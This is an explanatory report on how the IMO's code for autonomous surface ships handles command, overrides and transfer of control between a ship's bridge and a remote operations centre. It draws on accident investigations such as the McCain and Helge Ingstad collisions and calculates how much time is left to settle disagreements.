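A defender of the Code could reply that unconditional responsibility is useful because it is harsh. It stops a Company from blaming the software, and it gives masters a reason to refuse command of a badly designed ship. The second advantage depends on masters being able to refuse, which the evidence of commercial pressure on conventional ships gives reason to doubt. Da Luz's reading of the text is convincing, but he describes no incident in which a remote master was responsible yet powerless, and he does not indicate how often this will happen.

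He also connects the gap to the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea. Article 94 requires each state to exercise effective jurisdiction and control over its ships and to ensure that each has a qualified master. Article 98 obliges states to require masters to help people in danger at sea. A flag state may be failing in its own duties if it approves a remote master who is properly appointed but cannot make the ship carry out a rescue.

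Friedman (2026), in *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, raises a different objection, based on an advanced draft of the Code. She argues that requiring human oversight seems to contradict the definition of "autonomous", and doubts whether any function could be completely autonomous in practice. The contradiction is milder than it appears, because the adopted text defines equipment as autonomous if it can determine control actions without human intervention under specified conditions. Software that steers all night while a person watches meets that definition, even if the person could have stepped in.

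Her doubt is stronger as a point about staffing. Under paragraph 8.7.2, the people managing the ship should "always be able and prepared" to take over its autonomous functions. A Company that follows this recommendation cannot leave the console empty just because the ship is autonomous. Ignoring the recommendation creates the capability gap that da Luz describes.

### What happens before the rules become binding

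IMO plans to test the Code in an "experience-building phase", in which governments and industry report how it works on real ships. Da Luz would use the phase to study transfers of command between ROCs, poor connections and attempted overrides under time pressure. He would focus more on near misses than on uneventful voyages, and he is right to, because voyages on which everyone agreed don't show who prevails in a disagreement.

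Japan, which is running trials with four ships and two ROCs, suggested gathering the evidence with a standard feedback form, and South Korea suggested gathering it in three stages. In the discussion, some delegations wanted the phase to examine the roles of the master and the ROC, and some wanted to avoid making the reporting too burdensome. These aims conflict because a useful account of a failed intervention takes longer to write than a tally of completed voyages.

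The Committee agreed in May 2026 to hold the phase, but its working group ran out of time to discuss a framework. That task passed to the Committee's next session, along with a reporting template and plans for a data repository. IMO's official invitation, *112th session of the Maritime Safety Committee* (2026), gives the dates as 14 to 18 December 2026, so the Committee had decided nothing about the framework as of 5 December.

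Work on the mandatory version is due to begin in 2028. IMO expects to adopt it by 1 July 2030 and bring it into force on 1 January 2032, under a new chapter of SOLAS. In 2024 the Committee was aiming to adopt the non-mandatory Code in 2025, according to the International Association of Classification Societies (IACS, 2026), but adoption came a year later. Several delegations consider 2032 unrealistic and have suggested 2036. The working group acknowledged that the date was ambitious but kept the 2030 target for adoption, which it may revisit.

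## How is control taken or handed over?

The master is not always at the station that controls the ship. Under the MASS Code, people should be able to override the software immediately from any location where they can control navigation, but only one location should have control at a time. The Code does not specify who may demand control from whom, or whether the other side may refuse. On a particular ship, that depends on how the builder has set up the controls and on what the concept of operations allows.

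### How the two rules collide

In paragraph 16.5 of Part III, IMO says people should be able to override an autonomous or remote navigation system from the "location(s) where control of navigation can be exercised". The means of override should be simple, independent of that system, and able to transfer control immediately. Independence matters because an override button that is only an icon in the navigation software will stop working if the software freezes.

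Under paragraph 18.2.5, only one location should be able to control the ship at a time, both the ship and the ROC should clearly show which location has control, and control should not be lost during a transfer. Without such a rule, one person could put the rudder to starboard while another, unaware, brought it back.

Suppose that in the crewed version of the example, the ROC is supervising the software and the officer on the bridge wants to override. The Code does not say which location has control while software is steering, but the supervising station is the natural candidate, so suppose also that the ROC has control. On a narrow reading of 16.5, no one can control navigation from the bridge at that moment, so the officer has to ask the ROC first. On a broad reading, the officer can take control from any station equipped to steer, and the ROC loses control at that instant.

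The broad reading is better because it satisfies both paragraphs, whereas under the narrow one an "immediate" override has to wait for a colleague's consent. The definition of override suggests that the remote operator cannot then take control straight back, because once the officer is steering by hand on the bridge, the steering is no longer under autonomous or remote operation and there is nothing to override. Without that limit, the broad reading would seem to let the two keep taking control from each other until the ships collide. IMO may not have intended override to work in only one direction, and a control system will not enforce this unless somebody designs it to.

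The same gap can leave a master in command of a ship without being able to control it. The Code does not specify whether the master should be able to intervene directly, using a lever on the bridge, or only by telephoning the ROC. With only a telephone, the master depends on the remote operator's cooperation, and any prosecution for refusing would come months later, too late to avoid the collision.

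Another binding rule, SOLAS regulation V/24, helps the officer take control. As summarised in shipinspection.eu's *What does SOLAS require regarding the use of steering gear at sea?*, it requires that when an autopilot is steering in heavy traffic, poor visibility or any other hazardous situation, manual steering can be established immediately and a responsible officer makes or supervises the change. The regulation probably also applies when collision-avoidance software steers through the autopilot. If the bridge crew needed the ROC's permission to steer, the ship would have trouble complying.

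The concept of operations should contain the procedures and criteria for changing between modes of operation. IMO's template for it also has an entry for transfers between ROCs, and the record attached to the ship's certificate has a space for the "transfer of control conditions" of each approved ROC. A Company could complete all these entries without stating whether a station may refuse a request.

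### Conflicting commands and alarms

IMO also recommends that the navigation system coordinate with the ship's other systems to prevent "conflicting operational commands". For example, the system that monitors stability should be able to suggest a new course or speed in heavy seas, and it might suggest a turn into the waves just as the collision-avoidance software calls for a lower speed. The recommendation is about systems, but a designer could extend it to people by making the ship accept commands only from the active station. That would keep contradictory orders from reaching the rudder, but the ship would follow orders from the active station even if the person there was wrong.

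Alarms affect who notices the problem first. A dangerous-target alarm, which warns of another ship on a collision course, should appear at the control station that handles collision avoidance, and someone there should have to acknowledge it. Other stations may display the alarm for information, but only visually. If the ROC handles collision avoidance in the example, the alarm sounds ashore, while the officer on the bridge may only see a line on a screen. A remote operator who trusts the radio promise can acknowledge the alarm and carry on. The bridge should be able to see that the operator has acknowledged it, but not necessarily why.

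The master should receive alerts and have access to the alert system at all times, presumably including when in the cabin. This gives the master a chance to intervene but does not transfer control. In a ROC that looks after several ships, an operator should also be able to delegate one ship's alerts to another station, so the person who hears the alarm may have only just started watching that ship.

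### A transfer with time to spare

The Code's recommendations suggest five steps, though it does not set out a fixed procedure. Suppose the officer on the bridge asks for control while the ships are still 6 miles apart.

1. The officer requests control from the ROC, ideally by voice as well as by pressing a button, and gives the reason. The American Bureau of Shipping's *Requirements for Autonomous and Remote Control Functions* (2024) call for two voice channels between ship and shore for medium- and high-risk functions that need voice contact.
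2. The system synchronises the two stations. If the software is holding 10 degrees of starboard rudder and the bridge wheel is amidships, a careless transfer would stop the turn. The bridge also needs the current engine setting, the voyage plan and the list of ships that the software is tracking.
3. The remote operator briefs the officer on the radio call, the software's proposal to slow down and any faults. The officer mentions the fishing boat. For changes of shift within a control centre, the UK guidance note *MGN 703 information concerning the training and competence of remote operators* recommends overlapping watches so that the two operators can complete a full handover.
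4. The officer accepts by saying "I have control" and confirming it on the console. Until then the ROC should keep control, so that the ship is never without a controller.
5. Both stations show that the bridge has control, and the remote operator confirms this aloud.

The briefing takes the most time. At a closing speed of 20 knots, the ships come a mile closer for every three minutes it lasts. As with a change of watch, transferring control during a turn is riskier than doing so before it.

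### A forced transfer

In an emergency, the officer on the bridge has to take control before discussing the situation with the ROC. When the officer operates the override, the system stops accepting orders from the ROC and accepts them from the bridge instead. Ideally, the rudder and engine settings stay the same until the officer changes them. The officer then orders the turn, tells the ROC, and hears what the remote operator knew.

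That could be too late. If the other ship has begun turning to port, as promised by radio, an officer who takes over without knowing this and turns to starboard could cause the head-on approach described earlier. A good override therefore needs an open voice line so that the remote operator can at least warn the officer.

Paragraph 13.4.3 of Part II is the closest the Code comes to giving someone a right to seize control. When an "emergency alarm" goes off, "dedicated human operators, including the master" should be able to take control until the emergency is over. The paragraph does not require the consent of whoever has control, but it leaves open who the other operators are, which of them prevails, and who decides that the emergency has ended.

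It may not apply to an ordinary crossing, because the Code calls the alarm for an approaching ship a "dangerous target alarm" and does not state that this counts as an emergency alarm. A Company that wants the officer of the watch to be able to take over in such a case should therefore name the officer as a dedicated operator and list that alarm among the triggers.

A designer may also be unsure how fast the takeover should be. Paragraph 16.5 recommends immediate control, but the chapter on software calls for a takeover "in a time frame that minimizes risk and disruption to ongoing operations". That wording could justify an "Are you sure?" prompt, which would delay every deliberate takeover in order to prevent some accidental ones.

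### Release, priority or a switch

Designers can require the station in control to release control before another takes over, give one station priority, or fit a physical switch on board. The choice already matters in practice because DNV's *AROS Class Notations*, a set of classification labels for autonomous and remotely operated ships, include a "hybrid" category alongside onboard and off-ship control. But most published rules and descriptions of these designs cover several stations on one vessel, so they apply to a remote operations centre (ROC) only by analogy.

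Nobody can take control by accident if the station that has it must release it first. Aventics' *Marex OS II*, the manual for a propulsion control system, gives the example of children taking control by pressing buttons at an unused station, and concludes that the active station must always enable a transfer first. It also warns that this arrangement must cover the steering gear as well as the propulsion. Otherwise, a crew could have the engines under one station and the rudder under another, or lose track of which station controls what, as happened on the US destroyer *John S. McCain* before its fatal collision in 2017.

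The weakness of this design is that the person in control may not hand it over. In the example, the remote operator can decline, and the ship holds its course towards the collision while the officer argues. The ship also holds its course if the operator has fainted or left the console. A hacker who has broken into the ROC can keep control by doing nothing, without having to defeat any safeguard on the ship.

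A station with priority can take control without the other station's consent. Ships' engines commonly work this way. The bridge can operate the engine remotely, but only people on the engine-room side can switch control between the two. US federal regulations (eCFR) similarly require that manual back-up stations for propulsion be able to override all remote and automatic ones.

Switching engine control between the bridge and the engine control room is a long-established practice, but it still causes disputes. In April 2026, four industry bodies, including One Sea and the Nautical Institute, asked the International Association of Classification Societies for a single interpretation of the rules for it. Marine Link's *Industry Bodies Call for Harmonized Propulsion Control Changeover Rules* (2026) reports their warning that interpretations differ between classification societies and even between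 individual projects, so the order of priority varies and crews face safety risks. Switching control between a ship and a centre hundreds of miles away is unlikely to cause less confusion.

The main danger of priority is that someone takes control wrongly. An officer with priority might interrupt a remote operator halfway through a correct manoeuvre. Priority for the ROC is more dangerous on a crewed ship, because an intruder ashore could take control from the crew, and the crew could not take it back.

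A variant lets any station take control. The chapter *Remote control, alarm and safety systems* in the UK's instructions for high-speed craft recommends that only the station taking control be able to make the transfer. This applies to stations next to the main operating compartment, where people can probably see or hear each other. The chapter also recommends two-way voice communication between all of these stations. If a transfer fails, the craft should drop to low speed. That is a sensible default for a fast ferry, but slowing down could mislead other vessels if our ship were the stand-on vessel, which has to keep its speed.

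A physical switch on board could cut off the ROC's commands. It would work even if the software had frozen, and a hacker ashore couldn't reach it. The high-speed craft instructions apply a similar principle to faults. Once the crew has selected local control, even a damaged cable to the remote station should not affect it. The MASS Code has a narrower version for maintenance, recommending measures to prevent anyone from starting machinery remotely while authorised people on board are working on it. None of these provisions recommends a switch that disconnects a ROC from the steering.

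Such a switch is only useful if someone is on board to operate it. MARIN, a Dutch maritime research institute, concluded in a study of inland shipping that a competent operator must stay in the wheelhouse to regain control in time, unless the vessel has a reliable fallback. The switch can also lock out the rightful operators. A technician might leave it in the local position and go ashore, after which the ROC could see the ship but not steer it, or a boarder could use it deliberately.

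For the crewed version, the best choice is to give the bridge priority and a switch for taking control. The master should be on board, SOLAS protects the master's safety decisions, and the bridge needs immediate manual steering in dangerous situations. Some officers will take control when they should not, but a cover over the switch would prevent accidental use, and a voice line would let the remote operator object. It is also easier to correct an officer who wrongly takes control than an ROC that refuses to give it up, because the master can come to the bridge and order the officer to hand control back.

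In the uncrewed version, the single-location rule may not stop the officer and the colleague from sending opposite orders. The Code defines a ROC as a location, and one control station can have several positions, so two consoles in the same room may count as one location. The ROC needs its own rule, and the simplest is to give priority to the master's console. The American Bureau of Shipping also requires every operator station to be able to identify which system has control.

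Priority within the control room does not protect the ship if an intruder controls the whole remote operations centre (ROC). IMO recommends detecting such an intrusion early and having a separate mechanism to shut off the ROC's communications and control. The ship should then enter a fallback state or come under the control of another location, and the compromised ROC should reconnect only after somebody has verified that it is secure. The ship security plan should specify where control will go. If nobody is on board, only people at a second ROC could take over, and they would need enough information about the crossing to finish the manoeuvre the first ROC had begun.

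## What have accidents shown about unclear command and control?

In four of the five accidents below, the crew knew who was in command but either did not know which station or system was steering or were mistaken about the other ship. Command was in doubt only on the drilling rig *Deepwater Horizon*, which exploded in 2010.

Three of the five vessels collided with merchant ships: the US destroyers *Fitzgerald* and *John S. McCain*, both in 2017, and the Norwegian frigate *Helge Ingstad* in 2018. The fourth naval vessel, New Zealand's survey ship *Manawanui*, ran onto a reef in 2024. All five vessels had crews on board and nobody ashore could steer them, so the accidents apply to remote operation only by analogy. Warships also have far more people on the bridge than cargo ships do, with 14 on the *McCain*'s.

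### Losing track of what is steering

Before dawn on 21 August 2017, the *McCain* was overtaking the tanker *Alnic MC* in the Singapore Strait. The destroyer's steering was in "backup manual" mode, which let any control station take the steering without the consent of the station that had it, according to *Collision between Alnic MC and the USS John S McCain* (2018), by Singapore's Transport Safety Investigation Bureau. At 05:19 the commanding officer saw the helmsman struggling to steer and work the throttles at once. He told the team to give the throttles to the lee helm, the next seat at the same console.

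At about 05:20:40, steering control also moved to the lee helm. The helmsman had been holding a few degrees of starboard rudder to counter the current. The transfer centred the rudder, and the ship began to swing to port, towards a tanker less than 0.3 miles away. The helmsman's wheel no longer controlled the rudder, so he reported that the steering had failed.

The crew then made the swing worse. The commanding officer ordered 10 knots and later 5, but the transfer had uncoupled the two throttles, and the lee helmsman slowed only the port shaft. The starboard shaft kept turning at its old speed for another 68 seconds and pushed the bow further round, according to the US Navy's *USS Fitzgerald and USS John S McCain Collision Reports*. Around 05:23 an emergency station near the stern took control of the steering twice within 17 seconds. The sailors there tested the rudder by putting it 33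 degrees to port, the wrong way. The steering gear was working throughout, but the tanker hit the destroyer at 05:23:58, killing ten sailors and injuring 48.

The tanker's master thought instead that the destroyer was crossing ahead of him on purpose and, being a warship, was fast enough to get clear. His ship was being overtaken, so he kept his course and speed. At 05:21:17 he called the destroyer by radio and got no answer. According to the Navy's account, neither ship tried to make bridge-to-bridge contact. Both versions may be right, because he called on the channel that the Singapore pilots used.

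Investigators also disagree about whether the tanker's master could have done more. The Transport Safety Investigation Bureau thinks that stopping the tanker would have given him time to assess the situation, and might have prevented the collision or made it less severe. In its simulator test, another person in the master's position also slowed down instead of turning, but ordered full astern, whereas the master had only reduced to half ahead. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), whose 27 findings PassageMaker reprints, concluded that he could not reasonably have recognised the danger in time. One simulator run is weak evidence against that conclusion, particularly as the destroyer neither warned other ships by radio nor broadcast its position on AIS.

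The *McCain* collision complicates the case for letting the bridge take control without asking. The NTSB found that the lee helm had probably taken the steering unilaterally, and that backup manual mode had allowed this to happen by accident. It also found that pressing an emergency override button on the same console would have restored control and probably prevented the collision. The power to take control did harm when any station could use it unknowingly, but would probably have averted the accident if it had been attached to one button that the crew had practised using. The MASS Code's rule that only one location should have control might not have helped, because both seats were at one console.

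Several of the sailors at the controls had come temporarily from another ship with a different steering system, and the written procedures on the bridge did not explain how to transfer control. A remote operator who moves between ships with different control systems could be just as unprepared, even with years of experience. The NTSB's *Collision between US Navy Destroyer John S McCain and Tanker Alnic MC* gives the probable cause as the Navy's lack of effective oversight, which had left training and procedures inadequate. The NTSB addressed its recommendations to the Navy. Singapore's investigators made no recommendations because the Navy and the tanker's managers had already begun making changes. For instance, the Navy had told its ships to switch on AIS in busy waters.

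On the *Manawanui*, the crew's commands conflicted with the autopilot's. The ship was surveying the sea floor off Samoa on 5 October 2024, using two thrusters that could swivel in any direction to steer and propel it. The New Zealand Defence Force's *Court of Inquiry* reconstructed the events from the voyage data recorder. At 18:11 the officer of the watch turned the ship to a heading of 340 degrees, towards a reef. The Court inferred from the thrusters' movements that the autopilot was on by about 18:13.

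At 18:14:47 the officer tried to turn to starboard, away from the reef, but the autopilot held the ship on 340 degrees. He applied more power and still could not turn. He then ordered full astern, but the thrusters kept driving the ship forward, so each attempt to save it increased its speed. The ship had been making about 6 knots, and it struck the reef at 10.7 knots at 18:17:59. Almost ten minutes later someone asked, "do you want to take it out of auto now?" The crew regained control within seconds but could not get the ship off the reef. Everyone got off safely, and the ship sank the next day.

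The Court found no evidence of a steering or control failure and attributed the grounding to a series of human errors. The crew wrongly believed that the thrusters had failed. The drill for a failed thruster could still have saved them, because it begins with switching off the autopilot, but they did not follow it.

A supervisor was on the bridge throughout. Nobody had clearly defined the role, though people commonly understood it to include the safety of the survey. The supervisor was less qualified on the system than the officer carrying out the manoeuvre. The officer held the navy's endorsement for handling this ship, while the supervisor did not and had not finished the training courses on the thrusters. The two worked through the wrong remedies together. The captain, who also lacked the endorsement, reached the bridge 39 seconds before the ship first touched the reef.

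This is close to the "capability gap" that da Luz fears for remote masters, but it occurred on a ship where everyone involved was in the same room. The accident also supports the MASS Code's recommendation that an override should be simple and transfer control immediately. The *Manawanui*'s levers moved freely but had no effect while the autopilot was engaged. If a hard push on a lever had disengaged the autopilot, the first attempt to turn would probably have worked, although such a design makes it easier to take over by accident. However, the autopilot was much simpler than collision-avoidance software, because it held a heading and had no means of assessing whether the reef was a danger.

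### Two people in charge of one vessel

The *Deepwater Horizon* was a drilling rig and also a ship with its own engines. It used thrusters to hold its position over an oil well in the Gulf of Mexico. When it was under way, a licensed master led the crew, according to the National Academies. While it was attached to a well, an offshore installation manager was in charge. In an emergency, command returned to the master.

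On 20 April 2010, oil and gas surged up the well while the rig was still attached to it. One rule put the manager in charge and another put the master in charge, and which rule applied depended on whether somebody had recognised an emergency. The most important decision was whether to trigger the emergency disconnect, which releases the rig from the well so it can move away from the source of the fire.

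A division manager from Transocean, the company that owned the rig, happened to be on board. He testified that the master turned to him and asked whether to order the disconnect. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Chaos described as BP hearings resume* (2010), he replied that the master should do so if he hadn't already. An official at the hearing observed that the crew seemed to be looking to the manager for direction, although he was not in the chain of command.

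Regulation 34-1 forbids a Company to obstruct the master's safety decisions, but it doesn't address a master who waits for the Company's approval without being told to. A remote operations centre (ROC) could make this more common, because someone there is always in contact with the ship. However, the testimony is one man's recollection of a terrifying few minutes, and a master may ask a colleague's opinion without giving up the decision.

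Eleven people died on the Deepwater Horizon, according to the US Coast Guard's *Report of Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Explosion, Fire, Sinking* (2011). Professional Mariner reports that the Coast Guard faulted the flag state, the Marshall Islands, for indirectly enabling an ambiguous chain of command, which may have delayed disconnecting the rig from the well. The Marshall Islands answered that the rig had been certified under every applicable requirement. These statements can both be true if none of those requirements involved testing whether the division of command would work in an emergency. A flag state could make the same mistake by approving a maritime autonomous surface ship (MASS) whose concept of operations puts the remote operations centre (ROC) in charge in normal conditions and the bridge in charge in an emergency, but doesn't specify who declares an emergency.

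How much harm the delay caused is uncertain, because the crew's attempt to disconnect failed and an earlier attempt might also have failed.

### Clear authority and the wrong picture

The *Fitzgerald* accident most resembles the example crossing. On the night of 17 June 2017 the destroyer was heading south off Japan when the merchant ship *ACX Crystal* approached from starboard, which made the destroyer the give-way vessel. The officer of the deck, the US Navy's equivalent of an officer of the watch, had calculated that the other ship would pass 1,500 yards away, but that calculation may have used the radar plot of a different vessel.

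At 01:20 a junior officer saw that the *Crystal* would cross the destroyer's track, and at 01:22 recommended slowing down. The officer of the deck replied that this would complicate the traffic picture. By 01:25 the ships were 3 miles apart. At 01:27 the officer of the deck ordered a turn to starboard, cancelled it within a minute, and ordered full speed and a rapid turn to port instead. Nobody carried out those orders until a more senior sailor took over the helm at 01:29. The *Crystal*'s bow struck the destroyer at 01:30:34.

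Here two people on a bridge disagreed about an avoiding manoeuvre more than eight minutes before the collision. It was clear which of them had the final say, and that person made the wrong decision at once. The Navy's brief timeline does not record how firmly the junior officer objected, so it is impossible to tell whether a second attempt would have succeeded. The commanding officer had left the bridge at 23:00. His standing orders required a report when other vessels came within 3 miles, but nobody called him about the *Crystal*. If a Company writes down that the officer on the bridge outranks the remote operator, it should therefore also write down that an objection from either of them is a reason to call the master.

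The disagreement before the frigate *Helge Ingstad* and the tanker *Sola TS* collided involved both ships and a traffic centre ashore. Accident Investigation Board Norway's *Part One Report on the Collision on 8 November 2018* (2019) covers all three. The frigate was heading south through a fjord near Bergen at 17 knots on a clear night, receiving AIS signals but not transmitting them. Its officer of the watch had telephoned the traffic centre at 02:38 to report that the ship was coming. The operator logged the call but did not plot the ship on radar. At 03:45 the tanker reported that it was leaving its terminal with a pilot on board. The operator zoomed in on the terminal, and the frigate, 5.65 miles to the north, was off the screen.

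The tanker's forward deck lights, left on so that the crew could work, made its navigation lights hard to see. On the frigate, two officers handing over the watch discussed whether the bright object ahead was a quay, a fish farm or a platform. The outgoing officer later recalled selecting an AIS symbol and reading the name "Sola TS". The incoming officer took the AIS signal to be from a fixed installation.

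| Time | Distance | On the tanker | On the frigate | At the traffic centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 03:57 | 2,720 m | The pilot sees a ship that will cross ahead, but does not know its name | The officer thinks the tanker is a fixed object | The operator is not following the frigate |
| 03:59 | 1,510 m | The master flashes a signal lamp | The officer is about to edge to port, to give the "object" more room | The operator has just seen that the two ships are on course to collide |
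| 04:00 | 875 m | The pilot tells the frigate to turn to starboard at once | The officer refuses, because that would bring the ship too close to the "object" | The operator hears them talking and decides not to intervene |
| 04:00:47 | 250 m | The pilot is about to order full astern | The officer realises that the lights are moving | The operator has told the frigate that it must do something |

The ships collided at 04:01:15. Seven of the frigate's crew had minor injuries, and the frigate later ran aground and sank.

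It was clear who could turn the frigate, but its officer did not obey the pilot because the two were talking about different ships. The officer assumed that one of three other vessels, approaching on the port side, was calling to ask for more room. The pilot had given his ship's name and the order to turn, but had not mentioned that his was the brightly lit ship on the frigate's starboard bow. One more sentence saying so might have cleared up the confusion. The same misunderstanding could happen over the voice line between a bridge and a ROC. An easy remedy is that whoever objects to a manoeuvre should say what they can see and where it is, as well as what they want done.

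The accident is also some evidence against giving the bridge priority. For more than two minutes, the shore operator's screen showed a collision course while the officer who could prevent the collision misunderstood the situation. If the operator had been able to steer the frigate, he might have saved it. But he had lost track of it for most of the previous hour, took some time to remember that it had reported in, and first spoke to its crew only 31 seconds before the impact. A remote operator with the same screen and habits could not have taken over much earlier.

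The helmsman on the frigate's bridge had understood since 03:48 that the lights belonged to a vessel, but he assumed that the officers knew. Accident Investigation Board Norway traced the collision to the Navy, which had cleared officers for watchkeeping sooner and with less experience than before, as well as to the tanker's managers and the authority that ran the traffic centre. It made 15 safety recommendations.

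### Which failures recur

In all three collisions and in the grounding, the most common failure was that people kept believing a wrong explanation despite evidence against it. The *McCain*'s crew kept believing the steering had broken down when control of it was at the wrong station, and the *Helge Ingstad*'s officer thought a radio warning from the tanker was a request from somebody else. Giving another person the final say does not help if that person has accepted the same wrong explanation, as the supervisor on the *Manawanui* had.

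In three of the accidents, the crew had also changed who or what was controlling the ship shortly beforehand. The *McCain*'s crew transferred throttle control between stations in heavy traffic, the *Manawanui*'s crew switched to autopilot while heading for a reef, and the *Helge Ingstad*'s crew changed watch eight minutes before the collision. Each crew then had very little time. Impact came between 3 minutes 12 seconds and 3 minutes 18 seconds after steering control moved on the *McCain*, after the crew first tried to turn the *Manawanui*, and after the tanker pilot first questioned the traffic centre in the *Helge Ingstad* case.

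Unfamiliarity with the ship contributed to the *McCain* and *Manawanui* accidents. The *Helge Ingstad* investigators pointed instead to a general lack of experience. Two of the warships were not transmitting AIS, so the people around them lacked the ships' names and courses when they most needed that information.

Of the five accidents, only the *Deepwater Horizon* involved divided command, only the *McCain* an accidental transfer of steering, and only the *Manawanui* a forgotten autopilot. The accidents were chosen for their relevance, so they can't show how common any of these problems is. Only the *Fitzgerald* had a subordinate who proposed a safer manoeuvre and was turned down by the person in charge. Such disagreements may be more common than this suggests, because there is usually no accident to investigate when the person in charge accepts the advice.

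## How long is there to settle a disagreement?

If the dispute in the example starts when the ships are 3 miles apart, those involved have about 40 seconds to agree on a turn that will still give a one-mile miss. The ships are nine minutes from colliding, but the manoeuvre takes up most of that time. On the *Fitzgerald*, the collision came slightly less than nine minutes after one of the officers recommended slowing down.

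### The calculation

Assume that both ships move in straight lines and that our ship can turn instantly. Let t be the number of hours left before the collision. The other ship is then 16t miles east and 12t miles north of ours, so

**r** = (16t, 12t)

Our ship now turns 60 degrees to starboard and keeps its speed of 12 knots. It moves east at 12 × sin 60° = 10.39 knots and north at 12 × cos 60° = 6 knots. The other ship is still heading west at 16 knots, so its velocity relative to ours is

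**v** = (−16 − 10.39, −6) = (−26.39, −6), a speed of 27.07 knots

The CPA is the part of **r** that lies at right angles to **v**:

CPA = |16t × (−6) − 12t × (−26.39)| / 27.07 ≈ 8.15t

To miss by 1 mile, our ship has to turn 7.4 minutes (t = 0.123 hours) before the ships would collide. To miss by half a mile, it has to turn 3.7 minutes before. In both cases it passes behind the other ship.

Ships take time to turn, so we allow one minute, as if our ship ran straight on for a minute and then turned at once. A ship that swung steadily through the 60 degrees in about 100 seconds would lose about a minute, and a large loaded ship might lose more. The order must therefore reach the rudder 8.4 minutes before the collision. At 3 miles and a closing speed of 20 knots, the collision is nine minutes away, which leaves about 40 seconds to settle the disagreement.

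The data link's delay and the operator's response also have to fit into those 40 seconds. Suppose the link takes two seconds to bring the picture ashore and another two to carry a command back, and the operator needs ten seconds to enter the order. That leaves about 26 seconds for discussion, which is enough for three people to state their proposals but hardly enough for anyone to reply.

### What changes the result most

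The table changes one assumption at a time. It still allows one minute for the turn, and it leaves out any time for the link and the operator's response.

| Situation | Time left to agree |
|---|---|
| 3 miles apart, 60-degree turn, one-mile miss | 40 seconds |
| Both ships 25% faster | 20 seconds |
| Both ships at half speed | 2 min 20 s |
| Turn of 90 degrees | 3 min |
| Dispute begins at 4 miles | 3 min 40 s |
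| Half-mile miss accepted | 4 min 20 s |
| Dispute begins at 6 miles | 9 min 40 s |

The time available to settle a disagreement depends more on the range at which it begins than on the ships' speeds. If our ship could turn instantly, it would have to do so at a range of about 2.5 miles, whatever the two ships' speeds, as long as the ratio between them stayed the same. A dispute that begins at 3 miles therefore has to be settled before the ships close about another half mile. Slower ships take longer to close that distance, but it is nearly three times as long if the dispute begins at 4 miles.

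The easiest way to gain time during a disagreement is to accept a closer pass. COLREG does not prevent this, because it gives no minimum figure for a "safe distance". If the Company sets a minimum in advance, people under pressure will find it harder to convince themselves that half a mile is enough.

Even before any dispute starts, a ship whose bridge has to consult a ROC arguably needs a lower speed in busy water than one whose officer can act alone. Rule 6 of IMO's *Convention on the International Regulations for Preventing Collisions at Sea, 1972* (1972) requires every ship to go slowly enough to take effective avoiding action and to stop within an appropriate distance. The factors it lists include traffic density, stopping distance and turning ability. They do not explicitly include how long people take to decide, but the list is not exhaustive.

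### Link delay

The two ships close by about 10 metres every second, so a delay of a second or two hardly affects the miss distance. An interruption is much more serious, because 30 seconds without a connection would use up most of the 40 seconds. IMO recommends a connection good enough for safe operation, taking network delay into account, and the record attached to a ROC's certificate has a space for describing the delay. The MASS Code sets no maximum delay in seconds. For a collision dispute, the longest likely interruption is a more useful figure than the average delay.

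In *Study of the risks and regulatory issues of specific cases of MASS*, prepared for the European Maritime Safety Agency, Øie, Norstein and Johnsrud (2020) examined communication problems, among other topics, and imagined one bridge operator ashore supervising three uncrewed ships. One of their main concerns was that software cannot warn anyone about an object it has not detected, and an operator who is watching two other ships may not notice the object either. If that happened in the example, some of the nine minutes would pass before any disagreement began.

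### Comparing the response with the deadline

Researchers at SINTEF Ocean, a Norwegian institute, have turned this kind of reasoning into a general method. Rødseth, Wennersberg and Nordahl (2021), in *Towards approval of autonomous ship systems by their operational envelope*, define two times:

- The maximum response time, T_MR, is the longest an operator will need to reach the controls, understand the situation and be ready to act.
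- The response deadline, T_DL, is the shortest time for which the automation can keep the ship safe by itself.

Relying on the operator is safe only if T_DL > T_MR. Both times depend on the circumstances, so the method ties them to an operational envelope, the conditions and scenarios for which designers built the system. The envelope also specifies which tasks people do and which software does. If the ship can't stay within the envelope, it enters a fallback state chosen in advance.

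Fjørtoft and Rødseth (2020) explain how to calculate the deadline in *Using the operational envelope to make autonomous ships safer*. The designer divides an encounter into stages and estimates the shortest time that each could last. The deadline is the total of these times for the quickest sequence of stages that ends in the fallback state. In their example, the collision-avoidance stage starts when the predicted closest point of approach is below 1 mile, and the fallback is a full stop.

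The same paper gives rough response times based on experience with conventional ships. Adding these to the 8.4 minutes our ship needs shows how early an alert must come for the ship to miss by one mile.

| Who has to respond | Longest response assumed | Latest range for the alert |
|---|---|---|
| Operator already supervising | 10 seconds | 2.8 miles |
| Operator busy with other tasks | 2 minutes | 3.5 miles |
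| Master asleep | 10 minutes | 6.1 miles |
| Master asleep, slower estimate | 20 minutes | 9.5 miles |

In *A Criticism of Proposed Levels of Autonomy for MASS*, Rødseth and Wennersberg (2023) consider a 20-minute deadline feasible on the open sea, in fair weather and with a good long-range radar. They think an operator in a remote operations centre (ROC) would very likely need less than a minute, but they base this partly on an experiment with car drivers. These figures do not come from measuring how long people take to settle a dispute on a ship.

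On a crewed ship, calling the master is the best legal answer to a dispute. But in the example, an officer who wakes the master when the ships are 6 miles apart can't count on a decision in time to miss the other ship by a mile. Calling a sleeping master at 3 miles, the reporting distance on the *Fitzgerald*, would be far too late. A Company should therefore base the calling distance on the time the master needs.

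The method assumes that one operator answers one alert. When two people disagree, the longest response time has to include their argument, which has no upper limit if no rule specifies who decides. Nobody can then show that the response will fit within the deadline. Giving one person final authority helps to set that limit, even if that person sometimes chooses the second-best manoeuvre.

If the response could still take longer than the deadline, the ship needs a default action it can take without an answer. Rødseth and colleagues describe a controller that requests that the operator take over when traffic becomes too dense, and keeps steering in the meantime. If no one takes over by the deadline, it puts the ship into a state of minimum risk, for example by stopping and holding position. That may be the wrong default for a crossing encounter, but everyone involved should know the default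 before the encounter begins.

### Waiting is also a decision

While people argue, the ship usually keeps its course and speed, which is what the remote operator proposed in the example. The operator can therefore get that outcome by prolonging the discussion, without persuading anyone.

Each minute of delay takes about 0.14 miles, or 250 metres, off the passing distance that a 60-degree turn can achieve. Delay rules out the gentler manoeuvres first. Even if our ship could respond instantly, passing one mile clear would require a 40-degree turn at least 11.1 minutes before the collision, or a drop to 6 knots at least 10.7 minutes before. At 3 miles, it is too late for either. A 60-degree turn would still work, but after that only a larger turn would, and it may take our ship further into the water where the fishing boat is working.

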